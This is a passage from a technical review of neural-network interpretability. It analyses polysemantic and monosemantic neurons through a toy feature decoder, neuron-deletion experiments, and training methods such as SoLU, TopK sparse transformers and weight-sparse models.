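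The derivation assumes that the neurons stay active for all inputs and that their biases cancel exactly. The trained networks only approximate both conditions, so the minimum is not absolute, and a network could use 64 neurons with slightly larger errors on some inputs. A simple test of the explanation would be to give the output layer its own biases. These could subtract any constant left by the leftover neurons, so 64 of these neurons would be enough.

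### The pass-through reading

The third derivation begins with what an ideal decoder would do. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the conditional expectation, E[f | x], which is the average of all feature lists that could have produced the input x, weighted by their probabilities. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) gives this standard result for estimates based on linear measurements. In the feature decoder, the input is x = P f with no added noise, so every possible feature list gives exactly x when P compresses it. Their average must do the same:

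P E[f | x] = E[P f | x] = x.

If we compressed the ideal decoder's 512 outputs with P, we would therefore get back the original 64 inputs. The inputs may not determine which features are present, but they are themselves 64 known combinations of the features, and the decoder passes these combinations on at full strength (a gain of 1).

Suppose the compressed input in the triangle is (0.6, 0). The features might be (0.6, 0, 0), with only A present, or (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), because adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the compressed input. The input determines the differences between the features but not their average. Reproducing those differences with an average of zero gives (0.4, −0.2, −0.2). If features are rare, A was almost certainly present alone, and adding 0.2 to each output gives the right answer, (0.6, 0, 0).

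The decoder's task therefore has two parts:

y = P⁺x + n(x), with P n(x) = 0.

P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P. Of all the vectors of 512 numbers that would produce the 64 inputs, it gives the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. This first part is linear. The second part, n(x), contains everything that the input does not determine. The decoder has to infer it from the fact that features are rare and never negative, which requires a nonlinear function.

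This division suggests a different job for the leftover neurons. They might supply the linear part, P⁺x, while the clean neurons supply n(x). The matrix A would then be P⁺P, the projector onto the directions that survive compression. Its nonzero singular values are all exactly 1 and its average diagonal entry is 0.125, as the measurements suggest. On this pass-through reading, the upward tilt is a by-product of the linear copy, which is all that remains in the output when a feature is too weak to activate its clean neuron.

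Researchers who reconstruct images from incomplete measurements sometimes build this division into a network. *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems* (2018) introduces networks whose learned part can change only what the measurements don't determine, called the null space. Haltmeier and Hwang (2026), in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*, describe how such a network can start from a standard reconstruction and add learned corrections without contradicting the measured data. The feature decoder has no such constraint, so training would have had to produce the separation.

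### How to tell the two readings apart

The confidence-tilt and pass-through readings differ mainly on the clean neurons. A clean neuron could affect only its own feature's output under the confidence-tilt reading, but under the pass-through reading it must also correct errors that the leftover neurons introduce elsewhere.

These errors are small but numerous. In a projector, the squared entries of each column add up to that column's diagonal entry, here about 0.125. The square of the diagonal entry is 0.016, which leaves 0.109 for the squares of the other 511 entries, so a typical entry has a size of about 0.015. A feature at full strength therefore adds 0.125 to its own output through the leftover neurons and raises or lowers each of the other outputs by about 0.015. On the pass-through reading, the feature's clean neuron adds the missing 0.875 to its output and has many small output weights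 that cancel the errors in the others.

A rough calculation suggests that the network needs this cancellation. With eight features present, the false changes would add about 0.29 to the total squared error of an average example if nothing corrected them. The tilt mainly helps with features weaker than 0.4, since the clean neurons can handle stronger ones. An average example has about three such weak features, and the tilt reduces their total squared error by about 0.04. Without cancellation, the leftover neurons would add about seven times as much error as they remove, and training should have made their weights much smaller. The calculation ignores clean neurons that fire because of interference, but including them is unlikely to reverse so large a difference.

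A direct test of the pass-through reading is to check whether each clean neuron's output weights are orthogonal to the rows of P. If the pass-through reading is correct and w is the vector of a neuron's 512 output weights, P w should be close to zero, and so should the share of w's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the rows of P. For a neuron that affected only its own feature's output, that share would be about 12.5%.

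Compressing the network's outputs with P and comparing the result with the input also tests the network as a whole. Suppose one feature is present at full strength and the network recovers it almost perfectly. If the clean neuron corrects the other outputs, the result should be close to x. If it instead adds 0.875 to its own output and changes nothing else, the result should be about 1.9x, because the leftover neurons already account for x and the clean neuron adds another 0.875x.

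Changing the number of inputs would provide further evidence. Under the pass-through reading, the average slope should be 32/512 = 0.063 with 32 inputs and 0.25 with 128 inputs, regardless of how common the features are. The right amount of tilt, by contrast, should depend on how often a weak signal is real. A more revealing test would add a direct linear connection from the inputs to the outputs. It could supply P⁺x without any ReLU neurons, so the leftover neurons should shrink or disappear. That result would fit any reading in which these neurons compute a linear function, but it would show that they remain only because the architecture has no simpler way to compute it.

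The outcome of these tests is uncertain because a trained network need not behave like an ideal estimator. Haltmeier and Hwang compared an ordinary image-reconstruction network with one that could not alter the measured part. On images like those in training, the ordinary network had the higher signal-to-noise score, 19.2 against 15.9. On a different kind of image, the restricted network scored higher, 27.3 against 19.8. Their measurements contained noise, so matching the data exactly was not ideal. The feature decoder has no noise, but it has only one layer of neurons, and training might leave its output somewhat inconsistent with its input if that reduces the error elsewhere.

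The pass-through reading is more likely on present evidence, because it predicts the singular values, the average slope and its spread without any adjustable parameters, while the confidence-tilt reading predicts only a small positive contribution. Under both readings, the leftover neurons do something that concerns all features at once, but it is unclear whether this has much to do with confidence. If the neurons pass on P⁺x, the clean neurons make most of the decisions about whether a feature is real.

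### Related networks and open cases

No one appears to have published a replication of this analysis or a later study of the 65 neurons. The closest parallels are two papers on small networks that have to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using 50 ReLU neurons. That task is different, and neither network has a large group of clean neurons.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) examined a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. They found that its training targets accidentally contained an extra linear term, which mixed the features together. The network's advantage came from fitting that term and disappeared when they removed it. The combined input and output weights preserved about 50 directions and strongly weakened the rest. This resembles the leftover neurons' map, although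 the limit in their network was the number of neurons, not the number of inputs. In their network too, ReLU neurons that appeared to handle individual features were partly computing a linear map.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the linear term and trained a similar network to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each feature now activated a particular set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. The output weights were almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. Replacing them with an exact scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

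That network therefore also contains a pseudoinverse, but its neurons are polysemantic for a different reason. The network stores each feature in a set of neurons, and these sets overlap. Moving one feature's activations onto another feature's set changed the strongest output to the second feature every time. In the feature decoder, the leftover neurons fire for most features, and a feature's identity depends mainly on its clean neuron. So finding a pseudoinverse in the weights is not enough to show that neurons do what the leftover neurons do.

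Jermyn and colleagues did not repeat this analysis on their two other tasks. In the re-projection task, where the network must output the features compressed by a second random matrix, Q, the pass-through reading predicts a linear contribution of QP⁺x. The singular values of QP⁺ should vary widely instead of clustering near 1, because Q and P preserve different random directions.

In the absolute-value task, positive and negative features are equally common, so x and −x are equally likely, and they have the same correct output. A linear contribution changes sign with the input, so a linear copy of the input cannot help. Any leftover neurons in those networks must do something else, whichever interpretation is right for the feature decoder.

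The highly polysemantic solutions to the original task also remain unexplained. Jermyn and colleagues expect a similar analysis to help with the absolute-value task, but are less hopeful about these networks, which have no clean group to subtract. Their outputs could still be compressed with P, since that comparison does not require knowing what any neuron does. If the result matched the input, these networks would share the linear part of the solution with the clean ones, even though their neurons are very different.

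## Deletion experiments on selective and unselective neurons

Jermyn and colleagues could separate the leftover neurons from the clean ones because the feature decoder's output is a plain sum of their contributions. An image classifier or a language model has many layers, and its output does not split up this way, so researchers instead delete neurons and measure how much worse the network performs. The experiments do not support the simple view that a network depends mainly on its clean neurons, which would mean that deleting those should hurt performance most and that the mixed ones might be dispensable.

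### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three image classifiers. One had two hidden layers and recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). An 11-layer convolutional network sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network handled the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A convolutional network applies the same detector at every position in an image, and the researchers treated each detector as one unit. They scored every unit with a class-selectivity index:

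selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit that is equally active for every class scores 0, and one that is active for only one class scores 1. If the two averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.5.

The index is an imperfect substitute for monosemanticity. A curve detector responds to one feature but scores low, because curves appear in many classes. Conversely, a unit that responds equally to ten unrelated ImageNet classes and to nothing else scores 0.98, because its average over the other 999 classes is tiny. The monosemanticity ratio from the toy network would give the same unit only 0.1. Morcos and colleagues caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

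They then held each unit at zero and recorded the change in the network's loss on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095, close to zero, and deleting many of the highly selective units did little damage. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective units again did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

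Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a training technique that standardises activations, made units less selective and networks more robust to deletions. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network.

They deleted units by setting them to zero because, on CIFAR-10, fixing units at their averages did more damage. They don't explain this, but a ReLU unit is often at zero anyway, so that value may disrupt later layers less. The opposite is likely for the leftover neurons of the feature decoder. Their positive biases cancel only when all of them are active, so setting one to zero would leave a constant error in many outputs even when no feature is present. Setting it to its average would mostly preserve the cancellation.

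### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average performance was the wrong thing to measure. One of their networks, an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, had a unit that responded to beds. Deleting this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

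Deleting one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy, because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which by itself lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Some unrelated classes also gain slightly when a unit is deleted, which offsets part of the loss. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

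Judging a unit's importance by the worst-hit of 365 classes could exaggerate it, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also deleted random directions in the layer's activation space, each a mixture of many units. These deletions did less damage to their worst-hit classes, so the specialisation belongs to individual units.

Their results agree with the earlier ones on overall accuracy, where less selective units tended to matter slightly more. For the worst-hit class, however, more selective units mattered more. The two groups therefore contribute in different ways, and which one looks more important depends on the measure. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter for most classes, others only for particular classes, and some not at all.

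If a remaining polysemantic neuron has a general function, deleting it should harm performance on most classes. Deleting an edge detector should do the same, since edges help the network recognise almost everything, yet an edge detector may be monosemantic. Harm across most classes is therefore consistent with a general function but doesn't show that the neuron is polysemantic.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

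Deleting a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity).

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average covers all the units in the convolutional layers, with each layer counting equally. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at each setting, with these results for negative α:

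| Network and dataset | Selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

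A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, then, the networks had not merely moved the same selectivity into combinations.

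These experiments show that an image classifier does not need much class selectivity, but they are weaker evidence about monosemantic neurons. Rewarding class selectivity in an early layer discourages detectors for edges and textures, which respond to one feature but are useful for many classes. Losing those detectors could explain the drop in accuracy. In the feature decoder, where the score counted features directly, the clean networks performed as well as the polysemantic ones or slightly better.

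### Inhibiting or encouraging monosemantic neurons

A similar disagreement exists for language models. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) propose that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that training should therefore inhibit these neurons. They deleted French neurons from Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and, like Gurnee and colleagues, found smaller effects in the larger models. This trend weakly supports their proposal, since redundancy in the larger models could also explain it.

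To find monosemantic neurons during training, they use a score that needs no labelled features:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S².

Here z is the neuron's current activation, and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier activations. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, an activation of 7 scores 36/4 = 9. The score measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron. It doesn't distinguish a neuron that fires rarely for one feature from a neuron that fires just as rarely for five unrelated features.

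Replacing a high-scoring neuron's activation with its mean does not by itself inhibit the neuron. In one version, no training signal reaches the neuron. In another, training compensates for the missing activation by making the neuron respond more strongly. Wang and colleagues therefore reverse the training signal so that training reduces the activation instead.

This method raised the language model BERT's average score on a set of language tasks from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after further tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.9% to 81.1% in the smallest of three image models and did not change in the largest without tuning. It is doubtful that reduced monosemanticity caused these gains, because simple replacement improved the two smaller image models almost as much, even though it slightly raised the monosemanticity score in the researchers' own test.

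Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the claimed link between monosemanticity and model size. They used a different indicator, a neuron's bias multiplied by the length of its input-weight vector, and found no consistent relationship with size. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model was more monosemantic by this measure than its 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The two largest GPT-2 models scored higher than the medium one. Yan and colleagues warn that models also differ in their training data and methods.

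They then looked for changes within a single model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people prefer. In three GPT-2 models, it raised the monosemanticity indicator in the earlier layers but lowered it in later ones. Llama models have no biases, so for those the researchers measured how much activations differed between inputs, which DPO also increased. Adding a training penalty for correlated activations widened the gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. They therefore recommend encouraging monosemanticity.

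The recommendation assumes that uncorrelated activations are a sign of monosemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons can produce them too. Suppose one feature produces activations of (1, 1) in two neurons and another produces (1, −1). The two patterns are uncorrelated, but both neurons respond to both features. (This case is possible in Llama because the activations that Yan and colleagues measured can be negative.) More varied activations might improve preference training without making any neuron easier to interpret.

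*Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) also examined model size, using six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested 1,000 random neurons from each model on three sets of labelled text: nine human languages, nine programming languages and nine data sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average φ, then measured how much the scores for that label differed from the scores for all inputs. The difference was smaller in larger models.

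This is better evidence than deleting a few French neurons, but it covers only 27 broad features. A larger model might have separate neurons for particular kinds of Python code instead of one general Python neuron. Each would respond to only a small part of the Python text, so it could look less monosemantic on this test even if it responded to a single, narrower feature.

They also trained three Pythia models from scratch with a penalty on the highest-scoring 2% of activations in two middle layers. Accuracy improved by a relative 2% or so across three question-answering tests given without worked examples. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did equally well in the 410-million-parameter model but worse in the other two. The models trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps. On one of the tests, ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the 25% or so expected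 from guessing, so gains on that test are little evidence of better performance.

Neither recommendation has strong support. The reported benefits are small, and the measures behind them do not count how many features a neuron responds to.

### Neurons that distinguish word senses

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports a more direct comparison in GPT-2. The researchers chose words with two distinct meanings, such as "bank", and compared each neuron's activations on sentences that used one meaning or the other:

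sense selectivity = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ.

The numerator is the difference between the neuron's average activations for the two senses, and σ is how much its activation typically varies within a sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if this ratio exceeded 2, and sense-blind if it was active for the word but had a ratio below 0.5. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

The experiment deleted equal numbers of sense-selective and sense-blind neurons by setting them to their average activations, only at the position of the ambiguous word. To test whether the model still distinguished the senses, it compared the probabilities of words that indicate each sense, such as "loan" for a financial bank and "river" for a riverbank. The unaltered model was right 73% of the time. Deleting sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for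 sense-blind neurons.

The result confirms that the sense-selective neurons help distinguish senses, but it does not show that the sense-blind ones are useless. A simple classifier could identify the word from the sense-blind neurons' activations about 85% of the time, though it could hardly identify the sense. These neurons may therefore help the network recognise the word, which a test of sense accuracy would not measure.

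The effects on general prediction are also less clear. Deleting neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences with that sense, but deleting random neurons lowered it by 0.64 on the same sentences. The difference between the groups also shrinks in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, deleting sense-selective neurons changed the whole output distribution three to five times as much as the comparison deletions did. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

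The paper warns that sense-blind neurons can be mistaken for evidence of superposition. Under a standard test, a neuron that fires for both a financial bank and a riverbank counts as mixing two unrelated concepts because the model has too few neurons. The neuron may instead represent one feature, the written word "bank", before the model has determined which meaning applies. Across nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word used in two senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two different words with the same meaning.

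Shared word forms do not explain most polysemantic neurons, however. Correcting for them reclassified only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one GPT-2 layer, and 10.4% on average across layers. The researchers describe these figures as conservative. A remaining neuron that seems polysemantic therefore needs testing with different words, in case it is only responding to one word with several senses.

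### Redundancy, compensation and confidence

When deleting a neuron changes the output, that is good evidence that the network uses it, and the pattern of damage helps show what for. A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another neuron may carry the same signal. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deleting units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Five deletions reduced accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and ten reduced it by more than 40, whereas deleting random units had almost no effect. Leavitt and Morcos cite another group that found selective units unimportant when it deleted them one at a time, but deleting them together suggested that they help the network.

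Training against a type of neuron has a different weakness, because the network can compensate. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, single units in that layer became less important for particular classes, but units in the fourth layer became more important. An unchanged score after such training shows that the network found another solution, so we can't infer from it what the original neurons were doing.

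Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence. Deleting all the leftover neurons from the feature decoder would lower the output for a feature at full strength by about 0.125, but that output would usually still be the largest. In a language model, deleting an entropy neuron can change how concentrated the next-token probabilities are without changing which token is most likely.

Such a change can leave even the average loss the same. Suppose a deletion halves the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example. The loss rises by 0.27 if the first token is correct and falls by 0.73 if the third is. If the first token is correct 73% of the time and the third the rest of the time, these effects cancel, so accuracy and average loss both stay the same even though the deletion has changed the probabilities in every prediction. To detect a neuron of this kind, researchers also have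 to measure the entropy of the output.

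## Language models trained to have clean neurons

Researchers can also train language models to have clean neurons, instead of running deletion experiments on a finished network, and then look for neurons that stay polysemantic. Jermyn and colleagues similarly trained the feature decoder with negative biases to have clean neurons. Three language model designs make neurons compete, limit how many can be active at once, or remove most of their connections. Each made neurons or circuits easier to interpret, but none of the research teams showed that polysemantic neurons had disappeared.

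### Neurons that compete

The earliest of these designs comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, who changed the activation function in the MLP layers of Anthropic's language models. The usual function, GeLU, acts on each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Here x is the list of the neurons' weighted sums. The function multiplies each sum by its softmax share, so a neuron with a large sum suppresses the others. The table shows an example for a layer of four neurons. Its last column shows the effect of an extra LayerNorm that the researchers placed after the activation function.

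| Weighted sums | After SoLU | After the extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 4, 1, 1, 0 | 3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0 | 1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60 |

A strong feature with its own neuron (first row) passes through almost unchanged, while a weaker feature spread over two neurons (second row) shrinks to about a third of its size. Training should therefore tend to give features their own neurons.

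SoLU alone made neurons clearer, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. With the extra LayerNorm, models with 1 to 64 layers performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

Three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

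| Model size | Interpretable, ordinary model | Interpretable, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With only 60 neurons in each group, the nine-point difference in the largest model could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank. It may have shrunk because larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. For the same reason, the about 40% of neurons that failed the test in the smaller SoLU models were not necessarily polysemantic.

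### Features hidden in weak activations

The extra LayerNorm complicates these results because the raters saw the activations before it, while the rest of the model uses the activations after it. In the table, the spread-out feature is about a tenth as strong as the clean one after SoLU (0.37 against 3.79), but the two are similar in size after LayerNorm. When both are present (third row), the clean feature dominates and the other almost vanishes.

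Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models have two kinds of features. Some have their own neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no feature of the first kind is active. LayerNorm cancels the denominator of the softmax, so a model with the activation x × exp(x) would produce exactly the same output, and the denominator changes only the activations that researchers inspect.

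One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Weak activations were much more likely not to fit it after LayerNorm than before. He did this informally and knew which examples were which, but the difference was large.

The recovery in performance is also some evidence for superposition, since it came with the extra LayerNorm, which lets features share neurons again. The evidence is indirect, because LayerNorm can also help by keeping activations at a convenient scale, which was the original reason for adding it. The extra LayerNorm made neurons clearer by itself, too. A 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

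The researchers later became more pessimistic about their rating method because a neuron with one meaning when strongly active may have others when weakly active, especially if the model's design favours clean features among strong activations. SoLU gave many neurons a clear main meaning, but it seems to have hidden much of the polysemanticity rather than removed it.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

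Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons directly. Their main model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, so only about 0.1% of a layer is active on any token. The other neurons contribute exactly nothing, and there is no LayerNorm between the activations and the output weights to enlarge weak signals.

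The limit makes predictions slightly worse, but a wider layer can compensate. Across 35 models, the researchers found that

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256, the size of the residual stream. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. For the main model, with M = 32, the formula gives 1.44, close to the actual 1.466. Whether it holds for much larger models or more varied text is unknown.

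Wide layers with few active neurons also have more dead neurons, which the researchers define as neurons that fire on fewer than one token in a million. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons are dead, but doubling its width raises this to 22.9%. Both figures are from models whose training procedure gave neurons that almost never fired new random weights every 1,000 steps. Dead neurons are a by-product of training and fire too rarely to serve a general function.

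To score interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 neurons from each model. For each neuron, the language model GPT-4o-mini read the passages that most activated the neuron and wrote a description. It then used only the description to classify 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron, which half of them did. The score is the average share it classified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

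| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |

Width alone raises the score by about 0.1, and limiting the active neurons adds another 0.2. The Sparse Transformer's neurons are clearly easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss.

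### The neurons that scored badly

Korznikov and colleagues do not describe the low-scoring neurons. They report only the average score, so we can't tell how many polysemantic neurons remain. An average of 0.866 could mean that nearly every neuron scored about 0.87, or that 73 of the 100 neurons scored perfectly and 27 were no better than chance.

The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable meaning for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises. But the examples they published are less clear for weaker activations. A neuron in the fourth layer is most active on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At half its maximum strength, it responds to the word "a" in "something strange - a broken wheel". At a tenth, it responds to "that" in "One day she heard that" and to "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

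These weak activations might carry other features, or they might be noise with little effect on the output. The automatic score would rarely show which, because it samples active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires on them. The SoLU ratings have a more serious version of this problem, since nothing in the Sparse Transformer enlarges weak activations before they reach the output weights.

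Experiments on whole predictions give another hint about the less understood neurons. The researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce a prediction with all the others set to zero. In 15 of 16 test sentences, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12. For "The cat saw a mouse and started to", the full model gives "chase" a probability of 81.5%, and keeping only 20 selected neurons raises it to about 91%.

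The neurons outside that set therefore lower the probability the model assigns to "chase". They might do so by promoting other plausible verbs, as ordinary monosemantic neurons would. Some might instead reduce the model's confidence whatever the sentence is about. Korznikov and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so would require deleting the outside neurons one at a time across many kinds of text.

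The Sparse Transformer's design also prevents the pattern seen in the toy network, where most of the 65 leftover neurons seemed to stay active on every input. At most eight neurons in a layer can be active at once, and an always-active neuron would take up one of those eight places on every token. If the layer has no group of always-active neurons, the limit may have forced the model to do the same job elsewhere, perhaps in its attention layers.

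### Compressing clean neurons into polysemantic ones

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer with polysemantic neurons approximates a wider layer with clean ones. The hypothesis is hard to test in ordinary language models because nobody knows what the wider layer would contain. The Sparse Transformer already has the wide layer, so Korznikov and colleagues compressed it and examined the result.

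Distillation trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Here, the teacher was the MLP in the middle layer of the main model, with 8,192 neurons. The student was a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. Training minimised only the squared difference between their outputs. The final normalised error was 0.078, where 0 is perfect imitation.

To find out where the student represents each teacher neuron, the researchers measured how active the student's neurons are, on average, whenever that teacher neuron is active:

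a(s_j | t_i) ∝ E[s_j | t_i is active].

Here t_i is a teacher neuron and s_j is a student neuron. They then scaled the values for each teacher neuron to add up to 1. For example, if three student neurons have average activations of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first two are enough to reach 80%. A similar calculation in the other direction gives the teacher neurons associated with each student neuron.

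For a typical teacher neuron, about 20 of the 1,024 student neurons account for 80% of the total. For a typical student neuron, about 150 teacher neurons account for the same share. This asymmetry mostly follows from the sizes of the two layers, though Korznikov and colleagues call it the expected sign of superposition. If 8,192 teacher neurons each use 20 student neurons, there are 163,840 links, or an average of 160 for each student neuron. Each teacher neuron uses only about 2% of the student neurons, which is more informative because it shows that the teacher neuron's signal is not spread evenly.

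The four teacher neurons with the most influence on student neuron 310 show how unrelated the mixed features can be:

| Teacher neuron responds to | Words it promotes |
|---|---|
| "own" | parts of the body |
| "they" | verbs |
| "together" | "again" and "in" |
| "upon" | expressions of time |

Teacher neurons that are often active together use more similar sets of student neurons, so which features share a neuron is not random. The researchers measured this with a distance that is 0 when two teacher neurons use the same student neurons in the same proportions and 1 when they have no student neurons in common. The distance averaged about 0.29 for pairs that are often active together and 0.44 for pairs that tend not to be.

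This is not the most obvious way to avoid interference, because features that occur together are the most likely to interfere with each other. It may still be efficient if those features call for similar outputs. The measure could also contribute to the result, because it attributes a student neuron's activation to all eight teacher neurons active at the time, even if the student neuron responds to only one of them. This makes features that occur together look more similar and could inflate the figure of 150.

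The weights provide evidence that this problem affects less. For each student neuron, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of its teacher neurons, counting those with larger shares more heavily. The cosine similarity between this average and the student neuron's actual weights was about 0.60, where 1 would mean identical directions, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing. A cosine of 0.60 means that the average accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the student's weight vector.

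This is good evidence that compression can turn clean neurons into stores of many features, even when those features come from real text. It does not show that every polysemantic neuron is a store, because a student neuron that helped with every output would also be active alongside thousands of teacher neurons. A few such neurons would barely affect the typical figure of 150, so reporting the number for each student neuron would be more informative.

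Deleting student neurons, or training students of several widths, would also help distinguish stores from neurons with a general function. The student in this experiment had an eighth as many neurons as the teacher, and we would expect most of them to be polysemantic, so it cannot show which neurons would remain polysemantic in a mostly clean layer.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

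Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons. The models also had a mild limit on activity that left about a quarter of the activations nonzero. This limit is far looser than the Sparse Transformer's, so many neurons can still be active at once.

To measure interpretability, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits in weight-sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss. For the quotation-mark task, nine connections were enough. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, and another identified whether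 it was single or double.

Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller and clearer but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but they were difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the small circuits do not match the model's true computations. Circuit size also measures polysemanticity only indirectly, because a neuron can do one clear job in a small circuit and unrelated jobs on other text.

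### The neurons that stayed hard to read

Some polysemantic neurons remained. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in the more complex tasks were often spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. They also checked the quotation-mark circuit on ordinary training text, where only some of its units had a single meaning.

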